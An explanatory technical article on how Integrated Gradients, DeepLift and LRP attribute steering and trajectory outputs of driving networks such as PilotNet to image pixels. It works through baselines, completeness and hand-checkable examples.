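# Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP on driving networks: what their maps show and why regression outputs give diffuse explanations

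## Driving networks and attribution maps

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes with other inputs, into a steering command or planned path for a car. An attribution map gives each pixel of the camera image a signed score for its contribution to one number in the network's output. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) compute these scores. Researchers developed and tested these methods mainly on image classifiers, which name what a photograph shows. On driving networks, these methods often produce diffuse maps, with scores spread over much of the road scene instead of a few small regions. Maps from different moments of a drive can look much the same.

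Attribution maps are post-hoc explanations, which engineers compute after training a network, without changing its decisions. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) contrast them with intrinsic explanations, which are part of the network's design, such as an attention module whose weights an engineer can display.

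The demand for such explanations comes largely from end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. The conventional design chains separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) points out that engineers can trace a fault in this chain to its source, such as a missed detection. A single network offers few intermediate outputs to inspect.

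### PilotNet

The standard small example is PilotNet, built at NVIDIA in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) trained it to steer from a single front-facing camera. The input is a strip of the camera image, 66 pixels high and 200 wide, split into one plane for brightness and two for colour. A fixed first layer normalises the values. Five convolutional layers follow, each sliding small filters across its input and recording how strongly each filter responds at each place. The first three layers use 5 by 5 filters and move them two steps at a time, while the last two use 3 by 3 filters and move them one step at a time.

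*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) includes a diagram of the network's layer sizes. The image shrinks from 66 by 200 to 31 by 98, then 14 by 47, 5 by 22, 3 by 20 and finally 1 by 18, while the number of filters grows from 24 to 64. Each of the 18 final positions draws on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, almost the full height of the image. Fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons then reduce the result to one number.

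That number is the inverse turning radius, 1/r, with r in metres. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives +0.02 per metre, the same bend to the left gives −0.02, and driving straight gives zero. The designers preferred 1/r to r because r is infinite when driving straight, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

Training minimised the mean squared error between the network's steering command and the human driver's for the same frame. By March 2016 the group had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only frames where the driver was staying in a lane, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not favour going straight. They also added shifted and rotated images, each paired with a command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. The group used steering commands as the only training signal and did not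 label lane lines, road edges or other cars.

The name "PilotNet" covers more than one network. Bojarski and colleagues reported 250 thousand parameters for the 2016 version, which is consistent with a design that feeds the 1,152 numbers from the last convolution straight into the layer of 100 neurons. Their 2017 diagram shows a stage of 1,164 neurons in between. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) implements that stage as a fully connected layer, which alone adds about 1.3 million weights. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) uses the architecture with grey images of 102 by 364 pixels and only 54,000 training samples. A finding about one of these networks therefore only suggests what may be true of the others.

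### Planners that output a trajectory

NVIDIA moved away from the single steering output. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that a real car's path depends not only on the steering angle but also on the vehicle and the slope and surface of the road. The current angle also doesn't show where the car is meant to go next, and it is hard to combine with an obstacle detection system. By 2020, PilotNet was trained to predict a trajectory of 100 three-dimensional points, one metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along it.

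Current planners also output trajectories, but they take in far more. The Waymo dataset *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supplies images from eight cameras around the car, a route command (straight, left or right) and the car's positions, velocities and accelerations over the past four seconds. The route command and the car's own motion together form the ego state. The target is the car's path over the next five seconds at four positions a second, which gives twenty points with two coordinates each, or forty numbers. On NAVSIM, another benchmark, a plan covers four seconds in eight points (*FlowR2A*, 2026).

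A map over pixels leaves out the ego state, so it needs attention too. *S2Planner* (2026), which uses three front cameras, describes its network as a "camera-and-ego-state planner" and notes that working without lidar (laser ranging) does not make it an image-only method.

Planners also differ in how they arrive at a path. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, distinguish networks that regress one trajectory directly from networks that score several candidates. Their own planner is of the second kind. It uses the front camera, past motion and route command to propose several sequences of speed and turning rate, computes the path each would produce, scores the paths and picks the best. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a much larger system built around a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. According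 to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), it takes in several camera views and the car's recent motion, writes out a chain of reasoning and predicts six seconds of driving. In the version that *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) examines, the last stage turns random noise step by step into values of acceleration and curvature, from which the system computes the path. Curvature is 1/r, the same quantity that PilotNet produces as its only output.

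### Why engineers want the maps

A network that learns from recorded steering can pick up any cue that correlates with it. DAVE, a radio-controlled model car from 2003 and a forerunner of PilotNet, seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was low. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, workers changed the fences and banners around the course, and PilotNet stopped keeping to its lanes until the team retrained it on the spot. Bojarski and colleagues, who report both cases, also describe a subtler problem in their own training data. They shifted images sideways as if the ground were flat, which bends utility poles and other upright objects. A network could learn to infer the shift, and therefore the correct steering command, from the bent poles instead of the road. They varied the source camera to make this harder. High scores on a bent pole in an attribution map would be a reason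 to suspect that this remedy had failed.

Such traps are probably common. Tampuu and colleagues note that most recorded driving is straight and at a steady speed, and that camera images contain many spurious correlations.

Researchers also use attribution maps to analyse failures. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* uses saliency maps (a broader term for any picture of which image regions influenced a prediction) to predict when a PilotNet-style network will steer badly. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes statistics from the attribution maps of trajectory planners and tests whether they can warn of errors and collisions.

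In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues wanted their maps of PilotNet both to improve the system and to create confidence that it was responding to the right cues. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust. NVIDIA's 2020 account is less hopeful, describing the complexity of such networks as a property of the driving task and the loss of fine-grained explainability as a tradeoff for performance. A map supports trust only to the extent that it has fidelity, meaning that it reflects what the network uses, and bright lane lines can look reassuring even on a map that lacks it.

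### A number instead of a class

Most intuition about attribution comes from classification. A classifier computes one score per class, and a final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The decision boundary between "dog" and "wolf" is the set of images on which the two scores tie. An explanation can therefore identify which pixels raised the "dog" score above the "wolf" score.

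PilotNet outputs a steering command that can be any real number, with no softmax and no competing classes, so a small change in the output means a slightly different turn. An output of zero is also a command, and it may mean either that nothing in the image influenced the steering or that strong influences to the left and right cancelled. Anyone explaining a command must therefore choose a reference output to compare it with, such as the command for driving straight.

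A regression output has a unit and a sign. If the scores of a kerb's pixels add up to +0.004 per metre, the kerb accounts for that much curvature to the right, relative to the chosen baseline. The sign depends on convention. Right turns are positive in PilotNet, but the sideways axis in Waymo's coordinates points left, so the same swerve has opposite signs in the two.

An attribution map explains one number, but a Waymo-style trajectory has forty. An analyst could explain the sideways position after two seconds or the forward position at the end, and the two maps may differ. Yang and colleagues blank out image regions and measure how far the whole trajectory moves from the original, using this distance in place of a classifier's confidence. This gives one number for the entire plan but does not record the direction of the change, so a region whose removal sends the car left can get the same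 score as one whose removal makes it brake. Planners that score candidate paths fall between classifiers and regression networks because the chosen path has alternatives. An analyst could explain the difference in score between the best path and the runner-up.

### Attribution in a linear model

The idea of a pixel's contribution is exact in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs:

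f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ its weight and b a constant. A contribution needs a comparison, and the input that supplies it is the baseline x′, for example a black image. Pixel i receives the score

aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The constant cancels, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the actual image and the baseline. This property is called completeness, or conservation in the work on LRP.

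Sensitivity is something else. It is the weight wᵢ alone, the change in the output per unit of change in the pixel, whatever the pixel's present value. An invented steering model with three pixels, brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and b = 0 makes the difference visible:

| Pixel | Weight (sensitivity) | Brightness | Score against black | Score against white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | −0.002 |
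| 2 | −0.01 | 0.4 | −0.004 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |
| Sum | | | 0.014 | −0.046 |

The model's output is 0.014 per metre, which corresponds to a right-hand bend with a radius of about 71 metres. Its output is 0 for a black image and 0.06 for a white one, so both columns of scores satisfy completeness. Yet pixel 3, the most sensitive of the three, scores zero with the black baseline and highest with the white one. Both columns are correct, because each compares the image with a different baseline. On a road scene, a black baseline assigns little attribution to dark asphalt and shadow, even where the network depends on them.

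A real driving network is nonlinear, so a pixel's effective weight changes with the rest of the image. The gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, gives weights that hold only for small changes to one image. Multiplying them by each pixel's difference from the baseline gives scores that generally do not add up to the change in output. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP each use a different method to make the scores add up. For a planner, the analyst must also decide whether to hold the ego state fixed, so that the pixel scores account only for the effect of changing the images, or to give speed and route command their own scores.

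### From scores to a picture

For one PilotNet frame, an attribution method returns 39,600 scores, one for each of three colour planes at 13,200 pixels. The usual first step is to add the three scores at each pixel. This preserves the total, but scores of +0.003 in one plane and −0.003 in another cancel out and don't show on the map.

Many heatmaps show the absolute values of attributions, which discards their sign. This may be tolerable for a classifier, but in steering the sign gives the direction, so a kerb that pushes the command to the right looks the same as one that pushes it to the left. The displayed values also no longer sum to the change in output.

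The last step rescales each frame, often by its own largest value. Bojarski and colleagues scaled each PilotNet mask to the range from 0 to 1 and laid it over the camera image. Yang and colleagues take absolute values and divide by the total over all six cameras, which keeps the balance between cameras but discards the overall strength. After rescaling by the maximum, a frame from a straight road with a strongest score of 0.00002 per metre can look as vivid as one from a sharp bend with a strongest score of 0.002. A colour scale in the unit of the output, fixed across frames and with separate colours for left and right, preserves both the strength and the sign of the scores.

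## Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution map is each pixel's brightness multiplied by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that pixel, which a single backward pass computes for all pixels. But the gradient is zero wherever the function is flat, even if the output depends heavily on the pixel, and it is often noisy in deep networks.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the first fault with a network that has a single input:

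f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of image networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output here is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole change because it is the only input. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x a score of 0.

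In a driving network, x might be the contrast of a lane line. Once the line is distinct enough to follow, more contrast does not change the steering. The gradient at a well-marked line could then be close to zero, even though the car would leave the lane if the line were missing. Hidden neurons in a steering network can level off in this way, although the network has no softmax whose probabilities level off near 1.

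### Shattered gradients

The noise is harder to explain. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied it in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using small networks that turn one number into another. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU neurons with random weights, and they computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input could not be used to predict the slope at the next.

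They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers up to the output. Over eight layers, roughly the depth of PilotNet, it falls to 1/256. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, it falls only as 1/√L.

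These figures do not apply directly to a trained driving network. The proof covers fully connected networks before training and assumes that only a quarter of the neurons in each layer are active for both inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Two successive video frames also probably share far more active neurons, so their gradients should be more alike. But where the gradient does change this abruptly, image differences that no driver would notice can change a map built from one gradient.

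### The path integral

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by collecting gradients on the way from the baseline to the image instead of only at the image. The calculation starts at the baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. A number α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so the picture at that position is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of pixel i is its difference from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

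IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x equals 2α at position α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the input difference of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, every pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change f(x) − f(x′), and each pixel's score is the integral of its own term in the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues define their networks as having outputs between 0 and 1, but the proof holds for any real-valued output, including a curvature. They consider completeness most valuable where people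 use the output's numerical value and not only the top label. Their example is a model that sets insurance premiums, but the same applies to a steering command.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced pictures:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

For the one-input network, the score is 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.992 with 125. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and increasing m if they don't.

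*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of the image classifier Inception V4, suggests judging whether the gap is acceptable by comparing it with the size of the output. This works badly for steering, because the output is close to zero on a straight road and even a small gap looks large beside it. A fixed tolerance in the unit of the output is safer. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per metre, for instance, the largest acceptable gap would equal the curvature of a bend with a radius of 10 kilometres.

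The check covers only the numerical integration. Errors at individual pixels can cancel in the sum, and a map computed with a bad baseline passes as easily as one computed with a good baseline.

Integrated Gradients takes more computation on a planner, because each number in the planned trajectory needs its own gradient at each step. For a trajectory of forty numbers, a full set of maps with 100 steps takes 4,000 backward passes per frame. An analyst who only needs to explain the average sideways position can attribute that average directly in 100 passes. The result equals the average of the separate maps for the sideways positions, because Integrated Gradients is linear in the function it explains.

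### The axioms, and what they leave open

Linearity is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue for the method. They relied on axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the network and from the effects of the unnatural images that the test creates.

Their sensitivity axiom has two parts. If the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel must get a non-zero score, a condition the plain gradient can violate. If the function does not depend on a pixel, that pixel must get a score of zero. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same slope whatever the intermediate steps. DeepLift and LRP replace slopes with finite differences,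 for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks that get different scores from each other under both methods.

Any smooth path from baseline to image, not only the straight line, defines an attribution method that satisfies these axioms and completeness. The total is the same for every path, but the individual scores can differ. Suppose part of a steering network computes min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the strength of the left lane line and x₂ that of the right. The baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always smaller, so the left line gets the full score of 1 and the right line gets 0. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 3 gives the opposite result, because the output stays at zero until x₂ starts to rise. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley-Shubik method from economics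 does, gives each line ½.

The function and the numbers come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who concede that preferring their result to the even split is "somewhat subjective". On a real road with one faint lane line and one bright one, their method could produce an odd map that highlights only the faint line.

They justify the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that always ensures this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the same method from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that this strengthens the case for Integrated Gradients, but objects that each such result fixes the class of methods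 and the path in advance. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

### Choosing a baseline for a road image

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A black image meets both requirements for an object classifier, since it shows no object and scores low for every class. A steering network, however, may output a nonzero command for a black frame. If it outputs −0.003 per metre for the black frame and +0.010 for the actual frame, the attributions sum to +0.013, and the map explains a sharper turn than the network predicted. The baseline therefore also sets the reference output, so the first step in evaluating a candidate is to run it through the network.

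A baseline meant to be black can also be coded incorrectly. In the usual 8-bit format, PilotNet's two colour planes are neutral at 128, so an array of zeros produces a green image instead of a black one.

More seriously, even a true black baseline gives bright pixels higher scores than dark ones, as in the linear model. If asphalt has a brightness of 0.1, the sky 0.8 and lane paint 0.9, and the average gradient is 0.001 at all three, their scores are 0.0001, 0.0008 and 0.0009. Paint gets nine times the score of asphalt even though the network is equally sensitive to both. The sky also covers thousands of pixels, so even weak gradients there can add up to a large share of the map.

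The same problem occurs in other fields. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale omits the black parts of the animal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because it would give a dark lesion no importance, although darkness is a sign of melanoma. Asphalt is similar because its dark surface marks where a car can go. A white baseline would cause the same problem for lane paint and bright sky.

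Using a blurred copy of the frame as the baseline avoids choosing a fixed colour. But blurring hardly changes smooth areas, so the interior of the road again gets low scores, while the edges of lane lines and kerbs get high ones. A lightly blurred road also still shows which way it bends, and if the network gives almost the same command for it, there is almost no change in output to distribute among the pixels. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) therefore calls for a blur strong enough to remove all information.

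A random-noise baseline has no layout, but in any one draw some of its pixels happen to match the image and get no score, which leaves speckles on the map. The usual remedy is to average the maps from many draws. The averaged scores then add up to the output minus the mean output over all the baselines, a slightly different form of completeness that *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives. But noise is as unfamiliar to a network as a black image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) calls both outliers and says that replacing one with the other adds no meaning.

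Another possible baseline is the average of all training frames, which *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists among the standard choices for image classifiers. Photographs of assorted objects average to a featureless blur, but a driving camera is fixed to the car, so its average frame should still look like a road, with grey below, a bright sky above and a soft horizon between them. Pixels that match this average score near zero, and the map shows mainly how the current frame differs from it. Such a map would help explain why the car is turning in a given frame, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network uses the road surface at all.

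The most natural baseline for a steering command is a real frame from a straight road for which the network's output is close to zero. The map then shows what makes the command for the current frame differ from going straight. But the two frames differ in many ways besides the bend. If the baseline frame contains a parked van, the map can highlight the van's position even though the current frame shows an empty road. Averaging over many straight-road frames reduces this effect. This is a version of Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines from training images. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) warns that with such baselines the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

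Tests on image networks have not established which baseline is best. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that black, white, blurred and random baselines often yield inconsistent explanations, and it weights several baselines by their suitability for each image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines on two image networks and finds that their effects depend on the network, with no general pattern. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) positions the baseline relative to the classifier's decision boundary, which a steering network does not have. A driving team therefore has no established ranking of baselines to follow, but it can compute maps from several baselines and distrust any region that stands out with only one.

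### The images along the path

Even with a sensible baseline, most of the summed gradients come from images that a camera would not produce. With a black baseline, these images are darkened copies of the frame. With a noise baseline, they are mixtures of the frame and noise. With a straight-road frame as the baseline, they show two overlaid sets of lane lines, and the network's response to both sets contributes to the map.

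Unnatural images along the path can dominate the attribution map. For Inception V4, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the score of the correct class along the path from the baseline to the image. The score rises at small values of α and then flattens, and the large gradients accumulate in the same early stretch, so much of the final map comes from images still close to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the Shapley-Shubik method would suffer from artefacts because it evaluates mixtures of image and baseline unlike anything in training. A straight path produces less extreme mixtures, but the same objection applies.

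A steering command might swing right and then left as the frame brightens, before settling in between. These swings cancel in the sum of the scores, but the pixels that caused them keep their individual scores. Plotting the command against α shows whether this happens and requires only forward passes.

Some methods change the path for this reason. *Attribution in Scale and Space* starts from a fully blurred image and sharpens it step by step. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important pixels first, whereas the straight path changes all pixels at once. In its example, a photograph of a flower pot, less noise appears outside the pot. Flexible paths no longer guarantee symmetry, and when they depend on the network's gradients, they generally lose linearity as well. The map for an average of several trajectory points may then differ from the average of their maps.

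### Paths designed for driving

Straight paths are still used on planners, for example in *TuringPAI* (2026), which maps a planned trajectory over seven camera views. Two methods from one research group instead adapt the path to traffic scenes. Both build on the Aumann-Shapley value, a cost-sharing rule from economics that is mathematically the same as Integrated Gradients when the path is straight.

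*Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the first one Semantic-Informed Aumann-Shapley (SIAS). It relies on BlobGAN, a generative network that draws a scene from a set of ellipses, or blobs, each with its own position, size, angle and appearance. The group trained BlobGAN on 100,000 driving images with 40 kinds of blob, then labelled the blobs with terms such as "traffic light", "car" and "building". A blob score s measures how strongly each pixel belongs to a blob.

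SIAS divides the way from baseline to image into ten segments. In each segment it computes for every unfinished pixel the quantity

g = log(1 + s) × |∂f/∂x|

and moves only the tenth of the pixels with the lowest values, while the rest wait. Pixels outside objects and pixels with small gradients therefore change first, and each object fills in from its edge towards its centre. The aim is to keep irrelevant regions with large gradients from collecting scores. Since BlobGAN is differentiable, the calculation can continue from the pixels back to the blobs, which gives a bar chart of scores for objects such as "front car" or "left curb" next to the heatmap.

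The group applied SIAS to a classifier with four yes-or-no outputs for forward, brake, turn left and turn right. In one scene, the maps suggested that a green reflection on a building had contributed to the decision to drive forward. To test the hypothesis this raised, the researchers drew red circles on the validation images, and 27.6% of the resulting decisions were wrong.

The evidence that SIAS is better than other methods is weaker. Against seven competitors, including VisualBackProp and a variant of LRP, it placed the largest share of its attribution in the regions that mattered for the decision, and it ranked first for clarity in a survey of 50 people. But the researchers chose those regions by looking for where most of the methods agreed. A path built around objects also has an advantage when the test is about matching objects. Their explanation of why the path matters is also imprecise.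 Only the total attribution is independent of the path, as the example with two lane lines shows, but they write that in theory the choice of path should ideally not affect the results, and they attribute the differences to discretisation.

The second method, from *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), works with the values in a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It summarizes the scene by the product of gradients and feature maps in the following layer. Each step of the path moves in the direction that most quickly brings this product closer to its value for the actual input.

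An optimiser finds the starting point by lowering the score of the current decision enough to change the decision. For a model with three possible decisions, this means a score of about 0.3, just under the average of one third. The starting point must also stay within a distance of the input that is based on the distribution of features in the data, and the gradients there must be at least as large as at the input. With 100 steps, one explanation takes 6.7 seconds for a lane-change model and 28.6 seconds for a camera-based one, so the method can only be used for analysis after the drive.

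The lane-change model uses statistics about the surrounding vehicles to choose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right. The vision model is also a classifier, with four actions. The table compares the method with SAMP and with two versions of the method that each lack one of the new components. SAMP is a path method from image classification and the strongest competitor on most measures. Sensitivity-n measures how well the scores match the effect of removing features. The other two columns give the decision score as features are removed. The score should stay high if the least relevant features are removed first and drop if the most relevant are removed first.

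| Model | Method | Sensitivity-n (higher is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | SAMP | 0.642 | 0.831 | 0.152 |
| | Zero start, guided path | 0.626 | 0.821 | 0.166 |
| | Learned start, straight path | 0.608 | 0.808 | 0.171 |
| | Full method | 0.685 | 0.889 | 0.134 |
| Vision | SAMP | 0.779 | 0.794 | 0.125 |
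| | Zero start, guided path | 0.747 | 0.771 | 0.158 |
| | Learned start, straight path | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.166 |
| | Full method | 0.822 | 0.835 | 0.136 |

The gains are consistent but moderate, and on the vision model SAMP is still better when the most relevant features are removed first. With either new component alone, the method scores below SAMP throughout. The comparison omits ordinary Integrated Gradients, which combines a zero baseline with a straight path, so the improvement over it is unknown.

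Both measured models are classifiers. Shi and colleagues also tried the method on TransFuser, a planner that outputs waypoints, but could only inspect the maps by eye because the usual fidelity scores assume a single decision score. The learned starting point is also hard to use with a regression output. A curvature has no average score to fall below, so an engineer would have to choose a target command for the optimiser. If the target were zero, the obvious choice, the actual frame would already meet it on a straight road, and the optimiser could stop where it began, leaving no change in output to attribute.

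## DeepLift, LRP and VisualBackProp

DeepLift and LRP need one backward pass to produce a map, whereas Integrated Gradients usually needs dozens or hundreds. DeepLift and LRP start at the output and pass its value back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, until the shares reach the pixels. VisualBackProp, which NVIDIA engineers wrote for steering networks, is faster still, but it starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the output.

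A network with two pixels and two hidden neurons is small enough to check each method by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = 3h₁ − h₂

Both pixels have the value 1, so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and y = 1. Here y is a steering command in arbitrary units, positive to the right as in PilotNet. Setting x₁ to zero changes the command to −1, and setting x₂ to zero instead changes it to 5. The first pixel therefore shifts the command to the right and the second shifts it to the left.

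### DeepLift

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLift, which compares two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a baseline called the reference input. For each neuron, Δ is the difference between its activations in the two runs. The multiplier from a neuron x to a later neuron t is the part of Δt that DeepLift assigns to x, divided by Δx. It resembles a slope measured over the whole step from the baseline to the actual input.

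Multipliers follow a chain rule. To get from a pixel to the output, one multiplies them along each route through the hidden layer and adds up the routes:

m(xᵢ → y) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → hⱼ) × m(hⱼ → y)

The pixel's score is this number times Δxᵢ, and the scores of all pixels add up to Δy.

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU or another function of one number, the Rescale rule divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input and output of h₁ both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The ratio for h₂ is also 1. The multipliers are then 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5 for x₁ and (−1) × 3 + 1 × (−1) = −4 for x₂, so the scores are (5, −4).

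With (1, 0) as the baseline, the multipliers stay the same, but the first pixel, x₁, no longer differs from the baseline. The scores are therefore (0, −4), and their sum is the change from the baseline's command of 5. Someone who sees only this second map would conclude that x₁ does not affect the steering.

Neither baseline switches a ReLU on or off, so the plain gradient would give the same multipliers. With the baseline (0, 1), h₁ does switch on. Its input rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. The ratio is ½, and x₁ gets 2 × ½ × 3 − 1 = 2, which is exactly how much the command changes. The gradient at the actual input would give it 5. DeepLift corrects for the stretch in which a neuron outputs 0, and it solves the saturation problem the same way.

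#### RevealCancel

Like Integrated Gradients, the Rescale rule gives the weaker of two lane lines the full score for min(x₁, x₂). Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It splits the change in a neuron's input into a positive part Δ⁺ and a negative part Δ⁻, and measures the effect of each part both with and without the other. If f is the neuron's function and z⁰ its input at the baseline, the positive part receives

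½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δ⁻)]

and the negative part gets the same expression with the signs exchanged. The two lane lines then get half each.

In the example network, the positive part of the input to h₁ is 2 and the negative part is −1. RevealCancel assigns them 1.5 and −0.5, and the final scores are (3.5, −2.5) instead of (5, −4). These scores equal those of the Shapley-Shubik method, known as Shapley values, but in larger networks RevealCancel only approximates them.

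RevealCancel can also add noise. Suppose a neuron receives +3 from some pixels and −5 from others, and outputs zero both for this input and at a baseline of zero. The Rescale rule assigns zero to both groups. RevealCancel assigns +1.5 to the first group and −1.5 to the second, because the neuron would have been active without the second group.

Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one handwritten digit into another, and RevealCancel identified which pixels to erase better than the other backward-pass methods they tried. On simulated DNA sequences, however, the cleanest scores came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. They suggest that silent convolutional neurons in such a network mostly carry noise. PilotNet also has convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, so this combination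 is a sensible first choice there, though the evidence for it comes from classifiers.

For a classifier that ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, they also advise explaining the number that enters the sigmoid. Otherwise the scores of strong inputs shrink as the output approaches 1. The same reasoning applies to a steering network that ends in tanh to keep its command within limits. The scores are then in the unit of the number before tanh, not in curvature.

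### The rules of LRP

LRP has no second run and no explicit baseline. It starts from the output itself, whose relevance is f(x), and applies a rule at each layer. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, write the general form as

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, and zⱼₖ measures how much neuron j in the layer below contributed to neuron k. LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to these contributions. If the rule leaves out the biases, or the network has none, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to f(x).

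The LRP variants differ in how they define and divide the contributions. LRP-0 defines a contribution as the activation times the weight, zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ. In the worked network, h₁ contributed 3 to the output and h₂ contributed −2, so these are their relevances. LRP-0 divides the 3 at h₁ into 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, in proportion to their contributions of 2 and −1 to h₁. It divides the −2 at h₂ equally, giving −1 to each input. The total relevance is 5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂.

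LRP-0 can give very large scores when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their small sum. LRP-ε adds a constant ε to the magnitude of that sum before dividing. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, describes the constant as absorbing relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory. This makes the map less noisy, but its scores then account for only part of the output.

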